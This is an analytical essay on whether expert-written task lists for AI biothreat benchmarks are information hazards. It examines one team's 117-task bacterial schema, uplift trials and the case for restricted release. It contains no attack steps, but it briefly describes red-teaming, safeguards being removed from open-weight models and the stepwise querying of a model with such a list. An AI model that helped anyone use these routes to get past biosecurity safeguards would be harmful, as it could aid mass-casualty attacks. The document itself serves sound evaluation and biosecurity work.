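# Information hazards of a step-by-step task list for biological attacks, and its restriction to vetted users

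## Why evaluators list the steps of a biological attack

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them before release for dangerous abilities, including the ability to help a person make and use a biological weapon. Evaluators, who may work for the company, a government institute or an outside firm, need to know what that person would have to do. Some have therefore asked experts to write a task list, which sets out the specific activities an attack requires, in order and with as few gaps as possible. A good list helps an evaluator see which parts of an attack a model would make easier and which it would not, but it would also give a plan to someone who wants to carry out an attack.

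If the list omits a step, the test omits it too, but each missing step that experts add would make a leak more harmful. A team that holds such a list therefore has to decide who sees which part.

In 2025, several AI developers released models with stronger safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices real help in developing a biological weapon, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific report.

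### Harm from true information

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition covers film spoilers as well as bomb designs. Bostrom sorts the hazards by the kind of harm and by the form in which the information spreads, but only four of his terms matter for a task list.

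An enemy hazard arises when an adversary learns something and becomes more dangerous. The other three terms describe what the adversary learns. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea from which a capable reader can work out the rest, such as, at one time, the idea of a bomb based on nuclear fission. An attention hazard arises even when the information is already public, because an adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm, and pointing out the promising ones shortens the search.

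Attention hazards are the type that fits a task list best, though people tend to dismiss them by saying that everything is already on the internet. Any single entry may well be in a textbook, but the experts add the selection and the order. Bostrom warns that the better defenders focus on their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy, and a task list written for a safety test is very focused defensive work.

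He argues that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of the information far outweigh the harm. Clumsy suppression can also backfire, because an adversary who notices it learns that the information is worth having. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A team that announces it is withholding a list runs some of the same risk.

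Sorting harmful from harmless is harder in biology because so much of it is dual use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. The same technique can serve a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme, and a malicious beginner may ask the same questions as a student. Removing the sinister entries from a task list would not make it safe, because many entries are not sinister on their own.

### Measuring the help a model gives

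Evaluators look for uplift, the help a model gives beyond what other sources already give. A model that accurately repeats a library book gives little uplift, because the book was already available. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) treats uplift as the margin by which a model beats another tool, such as a search engine, on a set of tasks. A model can also give uplift by gathering scattered public facts far faster than a person with a search engine. Elsewhere, the word usually refers to a change in what people can do once they have AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on trial methods, avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always show.

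The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, described three main ways of testing in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2024). A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators use to compare models. In red teaming, people act as attackers, probing a model interactively and adjusting their approach as it responds, to see what gets past its safeguards. In a controlled study, one group works with the AI and another with ordinary resources such as internet search, and researchers compare how far the people in each group get.

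Controlled studies come closest to answering the real question, but *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse biological requests, points out that they are expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but a benchmark is only as informative as its questions, which someone has to choose.

### Where an outline becomes a plan

Ackerman and colleagues, at Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, derive their questions from a five-level hierarchy they built for bacterial weapons. Opening a bakery is an equally good example of how the hierarchy works.

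| Level | What it holds | In the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Category | A broad domain of activity | Premises |
| Element | A component of that domain | Fitting out the kitchen |
| Task | A specific activity that helps to complete the element | Choose an oven that the building's wiring can support |
| Query | A question someone might ask in order to complete the task | How much power does a deck oven draw? |
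| Prompt | The exact text given to a model | "I am opening a small bakery in an old shop. List three deck ovens that would run on a domestic power supply, and explain your choice." |

The top two levels form the schema, or abstract outline. Someone who reads only the bakery's schema learns that a bakery needs premises, equipment, staff and customers, which anybody could have guessed. From the third level, a newcomer learns what to do and in what order, because it lists a hundred or so tasks compiled by people who have run bakeries. It includes steps that newcomers forget, such as checking the wiring before signing the lease.

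Ackerman and colleagues judge that their categories and elements add nothing of substance to the published literature, but that an attacker could use their ordered list of 117 tasks as a blueprint. They therefore restrict the list to vetted users, people who have passed a check of identity, record or purpose.

The danger does not decrease at the levels below tasks, which are queries and prompts. Every query belongs to a task, so a large enough set of queries, sorted under their headings, reveals the tasks. A prompt is a query already worded to draw a useful answer. A team that runs the test holds both the task list, which in Bostrom's terms is mainly an attention hazard, and the model's answers, which can be data hazards if they are good.

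### What loose questions miss

Ackerman and colleagues give three reasons against replacing the list of steps with a few thousand assorted biology questions, which would avoid the list's information hazard. The first is that a total score over unconnected questions can hide what a model is able to do.

In the paper's hypothetical example, two models answer 100 questions related to biosecurity. Model 1 gets 40 right and Model 2 gets 50, so Model 2 looks riskier. The questions are then sorted into ten portfolios of ten, each measuring a different aspect of risk, such as the accuracy of the answers, their novelty, the damage they could do or the uplift they give. Model 1 gets four right in every portfolio. Model 2 gets everything right in the five portfolios that measure accuracy and novelty, and nothing right in the five that measure damage and uplift. The paper leaves open which model is riskier,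 but an evaluator who cares most about uplift would probably worry more about Model 1, despite its lower total.

The portfolios here are measures of risk rather than steps of an attack, so the example supports sorting questions somehow, but not necessarily by task. The paper gives a different example to support sorting by task. Suppose a model correctly answers only 25% of a set of questions about practical know-how, but those answers happen to add up to fairly complete instructions for one task. The score looks reassuring, but a person who needed help with only that task would have nearly all of it. A score can also overstate how much a model has learned. If twenty baking questions all depend on converting cups to grams, a model that masters the conversion gains twenty marks for one new skill.

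There is some evidence that models can score well on tests of hazardous knowledge without providing much real help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that GPT-4 answered 60 to 75% of a well-known set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, while earlier studies of a range of models found no significant uplift over the internet alone. The finding is still a reason to interpret scores cautiously, but those models are now old, so it doesn't show what current systems can do.

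Other researchers have reached the same design rule independently. In *ABC-Bench*, a benchmark from the biosecurity group SecureBio, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) consider it particularly informative when a benchmark's tasks match individual steps on one path to harm, because evaluators can then estimate whether a model would get someone to the end of that path. They acknowledge that their own benchmark covers only some of the steps. Another of their seven design principles is to minimise information hazards, which conflicts with this one. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) was sceptical of the immediate risk and judged that biological harm from AI was a future one, but it also called for more precise threat models and said that research on the whole chain from model to real-world harm was lacking.

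The second reason is that attackers differ in skill. A state programme employs trained scientists and would ask a model advanced questions, whereas a small extremist cell would ask for the basics. An answer that greatly improves the cell's chances may be useless to the state. Ackerman and colleagues think that earlier benchmarks focus too much on sophisticated attackers, since low-skill groups are more likely to attempt an attack, have more to gain from a model and can still do substantial harm. Low-skill groups are difficult to test for because their questions are the hardest to distinguish from innocent ones. The five levels also do not sort attackers by skill on their own. The team therefore had people with little or no biological training write questions alongside the experts, and attached all of the questions to the same tasks.

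The meaning of a score also depends on the user's skill. If the ten portfolios in the earlier example were ten tasks, Model 2 would get its user through five of them and provide no help with the rest. That is reassuring if the user cannot do the other five tasks, but alarming if the user already can.

Finally, much of the work in an attack is not biology. Even a bakery needs a lease and permits as well as good bread, and the oven it can use depends on the building's wiring. Ackerman and colleagues argue that the practical and scientific sides of an attack are also entangled, often in ways that are not obvious, and that a test written purely around biology misses this. They add that frontier models gave a lot of practical help in several of the team's earlier experiments. They cannot describe those experiments for confidentiality and security reasons, so outsiders cannot check the claim. They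 also want tests to cover the decision to attack, since access to a capable model might give someone the confidence to try.

Each prompt traces back to a task in the hierarchy, so evaluators can add up results at whatever level they need. The hierarchy also makes maintenance easier, because when a new technology changes one step, evaluators can revise that step without changing the rest.

The list may still be incomplete. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who worked on theirs has planned a biological attack. The experts relied on past cases and deduction, and a motivated attacker might find a route they did not think of. The team therefore recommends combining benchmarks with red teaming, in which testers can explore routes that are not on the list.

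### Who wants such a list

AI developers have the most direct reason to want such a list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* explains that many have committed, in published safety frameworks, to testing their models for dangerous biological knowledge and capabilities. They can also use a structured test to decide where to put safeguards first. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trial run on one frontier model identified the main sources of risk and the priorities for reducing them, although the framework's designers were judging their own method. The industry has paid for some of the work, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* lists the framework among the projects the Forum supported through its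 work with the AI Safety Fund.

Beyond benchmarks, any trial that grades a whole plan also needs somebody to decide what the plan's parts are and how much each one counts. For a trial of a model called Beam, the developer had Nemesys Insights build a scoring scheme of 14 weighted pass-or-fail indicators, which an expert applied to plans that novices had written with AI help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as small and its result as not statistically significant.

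Governments test models as well. The Frontier Model Forum's table of published evaluations includes work by the British and American AI safety institutes, alongside work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and research organisations such as RAND and SecureBio. Policymakers need the results to judge how large the risk is and whether a developer's precautions match it.

Biosecurity researchers also ask for the list so that they can check it. Ackerman and colleagues count it as a strength that they spell out their architecture, because other researchers, developers and policymakers can then criticise it. Restricting access reduces that benefit, since outsiders cannot find a missing task in a list they are not allowed to read. But these groups need different levels of detail. Policymakers can make good use of results totalled by category, while the engineer who runs the test needs the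 prompts, and a critic checking whether the experts forgot something needs the tasks.

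## What one research team published and what it withheld

Ackerman and colleagues had to decide which readers should get which level of their five-level hierarchy, and they give three answers in their paper that do not fully agree. They published the paper on 9 December 2025, as the first of three on a framework for building benchmarks about bacterial weapons. They call the outline at the top of the hierarchy the Bacterial Biothreat Schema. It covers only bacteria, but they envisage extending the approach to viruses and other agents. Each extension would produce another task list, and they would again have to decide who should see it.

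The AI Safety Fund supported the work. AI developers and philanthropies jointly created the fund in late 2023, and it is worth more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Its backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are among the companies most likely to use the benchmark.

### How the team made the list

The team drafted a rough outline from earlier work and published literature, then asked ten biosecurity experts to review it, especially for missing or misconceived parts. The experts' current and former employers include the White House science office, the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction and the University of Maryland's medical school. At this stage, Ackerman and colleagues also chose to call the outline a "schema" rather than a "biothreat chain", the term specialists often use, because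 "chain" suggests that each stage leads neatly to the next, and an attack can loop back on itself or follow several different routes. The finished outline has 9 categories and 27 elements.

The same ten experts then listed the tasks in each element, starting with the elements they knew best and the tasks they thought most important. The team wanted the list to be as complete as possible, but included only tasks that were specific to biological weapons and likely to remain core requirements for at least five years. Activities common to many kinds of terrorist attack were therefore left out. In the bakery example, choosing an oven would meet both criteria. Hiring an accountant would fail the first because any shop might need one, and buying this year's oven from a particular maker would fail the second.

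Both limits make sense for a benchmark that has to last, but they also make a leak more serious. The experts left out whatever was likely to change, so a leaked list might not go out of date.

After merging overlapping suggestions, the team had 117 tasks. The paper does not report the number of initial suggestions or how many of the final tasks only one expert had suggested. Publishing those figures would not reveal any task, and it would help outsiders judge how complete the list is. If several experts had independently suggested most of the tasks, an eleventh expert would probably add little, whereas a list of mostly one-off suggestions probably has gaps. This test would be rough because each expert started with a different part of the outline.

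The experts also labelled each task in four ways. They marked whether it is essential to success or merely helpful, and whether it applies to every attack or depends on the bacterium, the attacker's objective or the chosen route. They classed it as technical, operational or both. Finally, they estimated how much a language model could help with it, on a scale from none to extensive. Ackerman and colleagues call this estimate "hardly a definitive judgment" and meant it mainly to guide where they concentrated their effort.

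The labels make the list more hazardous because they show which tasks the experts considered essential and which they expected AI to make much easier. Someone with the labelled list would know which tasks to skip if money ran short and which to hand over to a chatbot. In Bostrom's terms, the labels add a second attention hazard because they pick out the most important entries. The team's note restricting the tasks does not mention the labels, and the paper does not report how many of the 117 tasks received each one.

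### From tasks to questions

Seven experts and eight non-experts wrote the queries. The non-experts, who stood in for untrained attackers, were graduate students or people of similar ability. Each task went to at least three writers, one of them an expert. Tasks marked in the earlier estimate for extensive help from AI went to five writers, including two experts.

The team encouraged each writer to produce roughly 5 to 15 queries per task. Each query had to be a question, concern something necessary to the task, sound like something a real attacker might ask, and avoid naming a specific bacterium. The writers produced 2,991 queries, or about 26 per task.

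At this stage, the team had to show tasks to more people. Each of the 117 tasks went to at least three of the fifteen writers, so each writer received at least 23 tasks on average, about a fifth of the list. Dividing the work this way limits what any one person learns. Ackerman and colleagues give some of the writers' backgrounds but do not describe any checks on them or any agreement to keep the tasks confidential. Such an agreement may well exist, since the team cites non-disclosure as a reason for saying little about its earlier experiments.

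For some tasks, the writers also received hints that the team had taken from sub-tasks the experts proposed while compiling the list. These sub-tasks are more detailed than the tasks and appear in neither the five-level hierarchy nor the published counts. If a team restricts its finished list but not its working notes, a good part of the hazardous information remains unprotected.

Researchers then cut the 2,991 queries to 1,361, or about 12 per task. They first removed questions that made no sense and questions that people could easily answer without AI, which are no use for measuring uplift. A second group of researchers merged equivalent questions. The team also removed questions about terrorism in general, keeping them for possible use in other benchmarks, and set aside a few specific enough to serve as prompts later. The paper does not give separate numbers for each kind of removal.

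The smaller set is not necessarily safer, because the remaining queries are those that ordinary search handles badly. A typical query in it therefore reveals more about where AI would help than a typical query in the original set did. The next stage narrowed the material further. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes the process that produced a dataset of 1,010 prompts, each linked to the same structure.

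### Three statements about release

Ackerman and colleagues discuss release in a note in the body of the paper, in the limitations section and in an appendix note.

| Place in the paper | Material | Position on release |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Categories and elements | Abstract enough to publish |
| Body | Ordered list of 117 tasks | For vetted users only |
| Limitations | The whole architecture, from categories down to queries | Needs a formal assessment before the team can share it widely |
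| Appendix | Details of four of the nine categories | Withheld from public versions after an information hazard review |
| Appendix | "The full schema" | Available on request to people with an established record of AI safety work |

The body of the paper publishes the elements but withholds the ordered list of tasks. It prints a few tasks and queries as examples, so the restriction applies to the list as a whole and not to every entry, which is consistent with treating the list as an attention hazard.

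The word "ordered" is slightly at odds with the team's own finding that an attack does not run in a straight line, but an order can be useful without being strict. A recipe helps far more than the ingredients alone, even if the baker can make the filling before or after the pastry.

According to the body of the paper, the appendix presents the final schema with all 27 elements. But the appendix gives details for only five of the nine categories, and only headings for the other four.

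| Level | Whole architecture | Five categories with details printed | Four categories with details withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tasks | 117 | 74 | 43 |
| Queries | 1,361 | 952 | 409 |

The team had already decided against printing the full list, so the tasks and queries in the last column would not have appeared in the paper anyway. The appendix note removes from public view the 11 elements, about two fifths of the total, and any explanation that went with them. The body of the paper describes these same elements as too abstract to matter.

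The team most likely wrote the body first, a review then took a stricter view, and nobody went back to change the earlier text. If so, the review rejected the team's own judgement of what was harmless. That would not be surprising, because people who have spent months on a subject easily lose track of what a newcomer would find informative, and people who write an outline naturally want to publish it.

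Alternatively, the reviewers may have agreed with the team about the hazard and still preferred to withhold the 11 headings. Readers can understand the method almost as well without them, so even a slight risk might outweigh the benefit of printing them. The paper gives no reasons for the decision. Other teams could learn from the first explanation that an outline can be more dangerous than its writers think, and from the second that they lose little by withholding material that is probably harmless.

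The team published the elements for five categories and withheld them for four, so the cutoff was not at the same level in every category. This is reasonable, because entries at the same level can differ greatly in how much they reveal. In a bakery's outline, a competitor would learn nothing from "fitting out the kitchen" but would learn the business plan from "supplying hotels for a year before opening a shop." A rule that releases everything at a certain level is easy to apply, but it would treat those two entries alike.

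Each of the four withheld categories has fewer queries per task than any of the other five. The average is about 9.5 for the withheld categories and 12.9 for the others. The paper does not explain the gap. Perhaps removing questions about terrorism in general took more queries from the withheld categories, but outsiders cannot check this guess because they cannot see that part of the outline.

### What awaits a decision

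The note in the body restricts the tasks but does not mention the queries, from which a reader could reconstruct the tasks. The limitations section covers the whole architecture, which Ackerman and colleagues concede might serve as a detailed blueprint "to an unknown extent". They conclude that releasing all of it to anyone outside the original research team would require a separate formal assessment.

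Taken literally, that includes vetted users, who are also outside the original research team. The body's sentence about vetted users would then describe a plan rather than a service already available when the paper came out. Yet the appendix reports a review that had already taken place. The statements are most consistent if that review covered only the outline, and the tasks and queries were still to be assessed separately. The paper does not confirm this, and the limitations section may have been written before the review.

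The offer of "the full schema" on request is also ambiguous, because the paper uses "schema" in two ways. In most of the text it means the categories and elements. But the abstract uses the name Bacterial Biothreat Schema for the whole architecture, including tasks and queries, and the table of counts for all four levels has a similar title. A successful applicant might therefore receive 11 more elements, or those elements plus 117 tasks and 1,361 queries. The narrower meaning is more likely, since the offer appears in the middle of the outline and the body makes separate arrangements for the tasks. Still, the two packages differ greatly in hazard, and a team handling requests should not have to infer from context which one it has promised.

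The body and appendix also differ on who qualifies. The team refers to vetted users in the body without explaining the vetting, but asks in the appendix for an "established track record of AI safety work". Such a record is fairly easy to check, but it is not evidence that someone can handle dangerous biological information. Read literally, the offer would include a researcher who studies whether chatbots flatter their users and exclude a public health official who has spent a career preparing for bioterrorism, though the team probably intends neither result.

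### Who reviewed it, and how to ask

The appendix note does not identify who did the review or who made the decision that followed. It could have been the team, its funder, an outside panel or a government office. The note also omits the criteria, so another team with a similar outline cannot apply the same test, and a reader cannot tell whether the reviewers looked at the tasks or only at the headings. The paper could have answered these questions without printing a single element, for instance by naming the type of reviewer and the levels they examined.

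The funder, the Frontier Model Forum, announced that the work was complete, with roughly 1,000 prompts, and that the dataset, the tool for using it and the research papers were all "forthcoming, pending an information hazard review". A list of news items on the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page dates the announcement to 13 June 2025, six months before the papers appeared. The announcement does not identify the reviewer either.

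The Forum gave more detail about another project in the same announcement, a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices. An independent advisory board of biosafety and national security experts would review all results before publication and determine whether and when to release them. The announcement also covered the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, which was already available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The Forum did not explain why one benchmark was ready to share and the other was not. The virology questions test whether a model can solve laboratory problems, whereas the bacterial benchmark follows the course of an attack, and that difference alone could justify more caution.

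Ackerman and colleagues do not explain who judges a request for access, what evidence an applicant must supply or what a successful applicant may do with the material. The paper's public record lists only the version of 9 December 2025, with no revision to reconcile the three statements. In their third paper, about a trial run of the prompts, the team refers to a separate implementation guide but sets out no access procedure. Without written rules, whoever opens the email has to decide each case afresh, and similar applicants may get different answers.

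Withholding most of a hazardous test set is not unusual in the field. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which cites the schema paper, describes a set of 107 evaluations. Only two paired examples are public, and the paper calls restricted access to the full set accepted practice in biosecurity research.

Outside researchers have been able to criticise the framework from its published parts, as the team hoped. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) calls it an important step towards more realistic testing but objects that it centres on tasks, has no explicit scale for how serious a misuse has become, and does not model misuse as a life cycle. The last objection is debatable, since the published outline follows an attack from beginning to end. All three objections concern the framework's published design, not the completeness of the list.

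## Estimating the harm of open publication

Ackerman and colleagues did not describe the formal assessment they wanted before any wider release. Lewis, Millett and colleagues supply most of what it would need in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018). They hold that the danger of a piece of biological information depends on who might use it and what they already know, so they reject the usual single scale from openness to secrecy. Their advice, applied to a task list, amounts to roughly five questions, though they do not set out a procedure themselves.

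1. What does the list add to public sources?
2. Which attackers would it help?
3. How much would defenders gain from it?
4. How much of that gain would remain if only vetted users had the list?
5. Could the team undo the release if it proved harmful?

This order saves work because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. If the list adds nothing to public sources, the team can publish it without answering the rest.

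### What the list adds, and for whom

Lewis and colleagues suggest that information is high-risk only if it gives someone a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. Many harmful projects need several pieces of information, and one piece matters less while most of the others are missing. The pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous.

A task list gives little detail about how to carry out a biological attack, but it shows what the whole process involves, so a reader can tell what information they still lack. The list is almost useless to someone who cannot find that information, and it becomes more useful as the information becomes easier to find. AI models make it easier to find, so a list could become more hazardous while its text stays the same. Lewis and colleagues recommend judging a hazard under likely future conditions as well as present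 ones. For the bacterial list, that means looking at least five years ahead, since the experts chose tasks that they expected to last that long.

How much the list adds also depends on who reads it. If the only likely attackers are few and sophisticated, Lewis and colleagues see little harm in sharing an insight that is easy to discover, because those attackers probably know it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may not reach even an easy insight on their own.

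RAND (2026) makes a similar distinction in its strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual with few resources, but a well-funded group or a state programme is harder to block and may respond more to the cost of an attack or the odds of getting caught. Restricting a task list therefore does almost nothing to hinder a state, which can pay its own experts to write one. It matters most for small, unskilled groups, which Ackerman and colleagues consider more likely to attempt an attack. It may also matter for a group that has money but no experience. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can substitute for other resources, and a good list would partly replace an adviser the group could not recruit.

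### What restriction costs defenders

A task list may be very valuable to defenders and still be a poor candidate for open publication, because the benefit of publishing it openly is only the value that would be lost by restricting it. Large AI developers and government testers can apply for access, so restriction costs them some time. Outside critics lose more, as do researchers who have no contact with the team or do not know they can ask for access.

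Restricting the list might also hurt small developers. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Only one family met all the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. Developers of these models could use an openly published list without applying for access. But the lack of such lists is probably not the main reason they test so little, since they could already use public benchmarks.

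Secrecy can also make it harder to discover that a danger is smaller than it looked, as happened with a botulinum toxin identified in 2013. Scientists believed the toxin was a new type, and existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise it. They published the finding but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claim about antitoxins.

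A restricted task list could hide errors in the same way, but the loss would probably be smaller, because only a fairly small number of organisations test AI models for biological risk, whereas any laboratory might have helped with an antitoxin. The team can also warn others without publishing the list, by reporting that a particular model gave too much help. Lewis and colleagues favour such intermediate arrangements, including checks on who gets access, because they want disclosure to help defenders as much as possible relative to attackers.

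### Whether the team can change its mind

A team that starts with restricted access can still publish later, but it cannot recall copies after publishing. Trying to recall them may even make things worse. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late, well-publicised dispute about secrecy draws attention to the information and shows attackers which approaches experts fear. In their example, a virologist presented worrying influenza experiments at a conference in September 2011, before an American advisory board recommended against publishing the work. Two governments and the World Health Organization then became involved in the dispute.

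Publication is permanent, which is a good reason to begin with a narrow release, but even a narrow release is only partly reversible. A leak by a vetted user would be just as permanent, and each new user slightly raises the chance of one.

### A break-even example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that restricted release gives defenders 1 unit less benefit than open publication, and that an attack would do 1,000,000 units of harm. If open publication raises the chance of an attack by *p*, it adds *p* × 1,000,000 units of expected harm. Open publication is worse once that exceeds 1, so the break-even point is a rise of one in a million. More generally, the team finds the break-even point by dividing the benefit lost through restriction by the harm of an attack.

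| Invented case | Benefit lost through restriction | Cost of an attack | Break-even rise in the chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Restriction shuts out many useful researchers | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The attack is much smaller | 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The attack is much larger | 1 | 100,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |

Restriction can be worth trying even without perfect security, because leaks change the result less than one might expect. If a restricted list has a 20% chance of leaking, and a leak does as much harm as publication, then restriction prevents 80% of the added risk. The break-even point at the start rises from 1 to 1.25 in a million. A 90% chance of a leak would raise it only to 10 in a million.

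The harm an attack would do makes a far bigger difference, and it varies enormously. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, discusses planning for a pandemic at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which she says caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. If the loss to defenders from restriction is equivalent to one life, the break-even point is one in five for an attack like the letters and one in 70 million for a pandemic that kills 70 million. A list that covers only bacteria may not belong near the upper end, because many bacterial weapons would not spread from person to person. The team has to decide which attack to consider before the calculation can be meaningful.

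Defensive work is meant to lower the chance of an attack, so the example should not treat the defenders' benefit as separate from that chance. If an outside reader of a public list noticed a gap in a model's safeguards and the developer fixed it, publication would have prevented some risk as well as creating some. So *p* has to be the net change in the chance of an attack. The same tiny threshold could then favour publication, if openness prevented slightly more attacks than it enabled. In either case, very small changes in the chance of a terrible event outweigh nearly everything else in the sum.

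### Why nobody can measure that chance

Biological attacks are too rare to provide the data for this estimate. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history. Even if the yearly chance of a deadlier attack had stayed constant, 25 years without one would be statistically compatible with any chance from zero to about 11% a year. That range is more than 100,000 times wider than the one-in-a-million change the team wants to detect.

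Experiments cannot measure this harm either, because nobody can observe how many attacks would occur both with and without publication. Testing part of the list in practice would create the danger that the team wants to avoid. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who want to demonstrate a weakness to take as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard, and warns that a practical demonstration may worsen the information hazard.

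The estimate therefore depends on expert judgement, and experts disagree, even within RAND. Brent and McKelvey concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Their RAND colleague Guerra said in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The two views may be compatible, depending on which thresholds she meant. Researchers also disagree about why attacks have been so rare. If few people want to commit one, publishing the list would do little harm, but if some people want to and do not know how, it could do a lot.

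There is some sign of interest in biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports a disclosure that people had used Anthropic's Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", after which Anthropic banned and reported accounts. But a count of suspicious users would not show how many more of them would succeed if they had a task list.

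Nobody knows enough to give a precise probability that publication would lead to an attack. The team can still estimate how large a rise in the probability of an attack would cancel out the benefits of publication, and ask whether it can confidently rule out a larger rise. It probably cannot do so for a complete, ordered list. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

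Applied mechanically, this reasoning would forbid publishing almost anything. Nobody can rule out a one-in-a-million effect from a microbiology textbook, or from the outline that Ackerman and colleagues published. But restricting textbooks would do great and certain harm because millions of people need them, while few people need the ordered list. The team can measure the harm of restricting the list by counting the legitimate applicants it turns away and the weeks that others wait. Even with the same estimate of attack risk, the case for restriction is stronger if the team runs access well and weaker if it leaves applicants without a reply.

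### What information alone achieves

Several studies have tested how much people gain from information that a model supplies. They give only indirect evidence of how much a list might add.

The earliest of these studies, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people at student level. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet with GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone worked through five written tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

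GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, and with 100 participants the study could have detected only very large effects. OpenAI withheld its task list and scoring guide as information hazards. It also gave each task a different biological agent so that participants, though they could still learn individual facts, would not come away with one connected plan.

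A much longer trial in the summer of 2025 tested laboratory work, which written answers leave out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

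Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and a larger share of them started the tasks. Yet both groups named YouTube as their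 most helpful resource.

The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack, because the laboratory was fully equipped and participants did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. The trial may also understate the abilities of current models, since the participants were beginners using models that are now more than a year old.

The gains were much larger on digital work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study from Scale AI and SecureBio, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. The novices had up to 13 hours for some problems. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with the internet alone and just over 17% for novices with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's headline is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and a review,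 *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the figure in those words. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer, not the share of answers that are correct.

Novices with AI models scored much higher on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test than novices without them (27.7% compared with 5.1%). Experts without models scored 22.2%. Models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. Nearly 90% of the participants with models did not indicate any difficulty with the models' safeguards, though this is weaker evidence than if they had said they had none.

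Safeguards matter even less for open-weight models. In an interview with RAND, Guerra says her team found that the ones it tested were about as capable as the leading closed models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and within reach of many capable actors. After release, a developer can no longer enforce its controls. Someone with a task list and such a model could ask about each task in turn, and no company could refuse or notice the pattern. Guerra adds that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long pathway, and that testing the risk from end to end is very hard.

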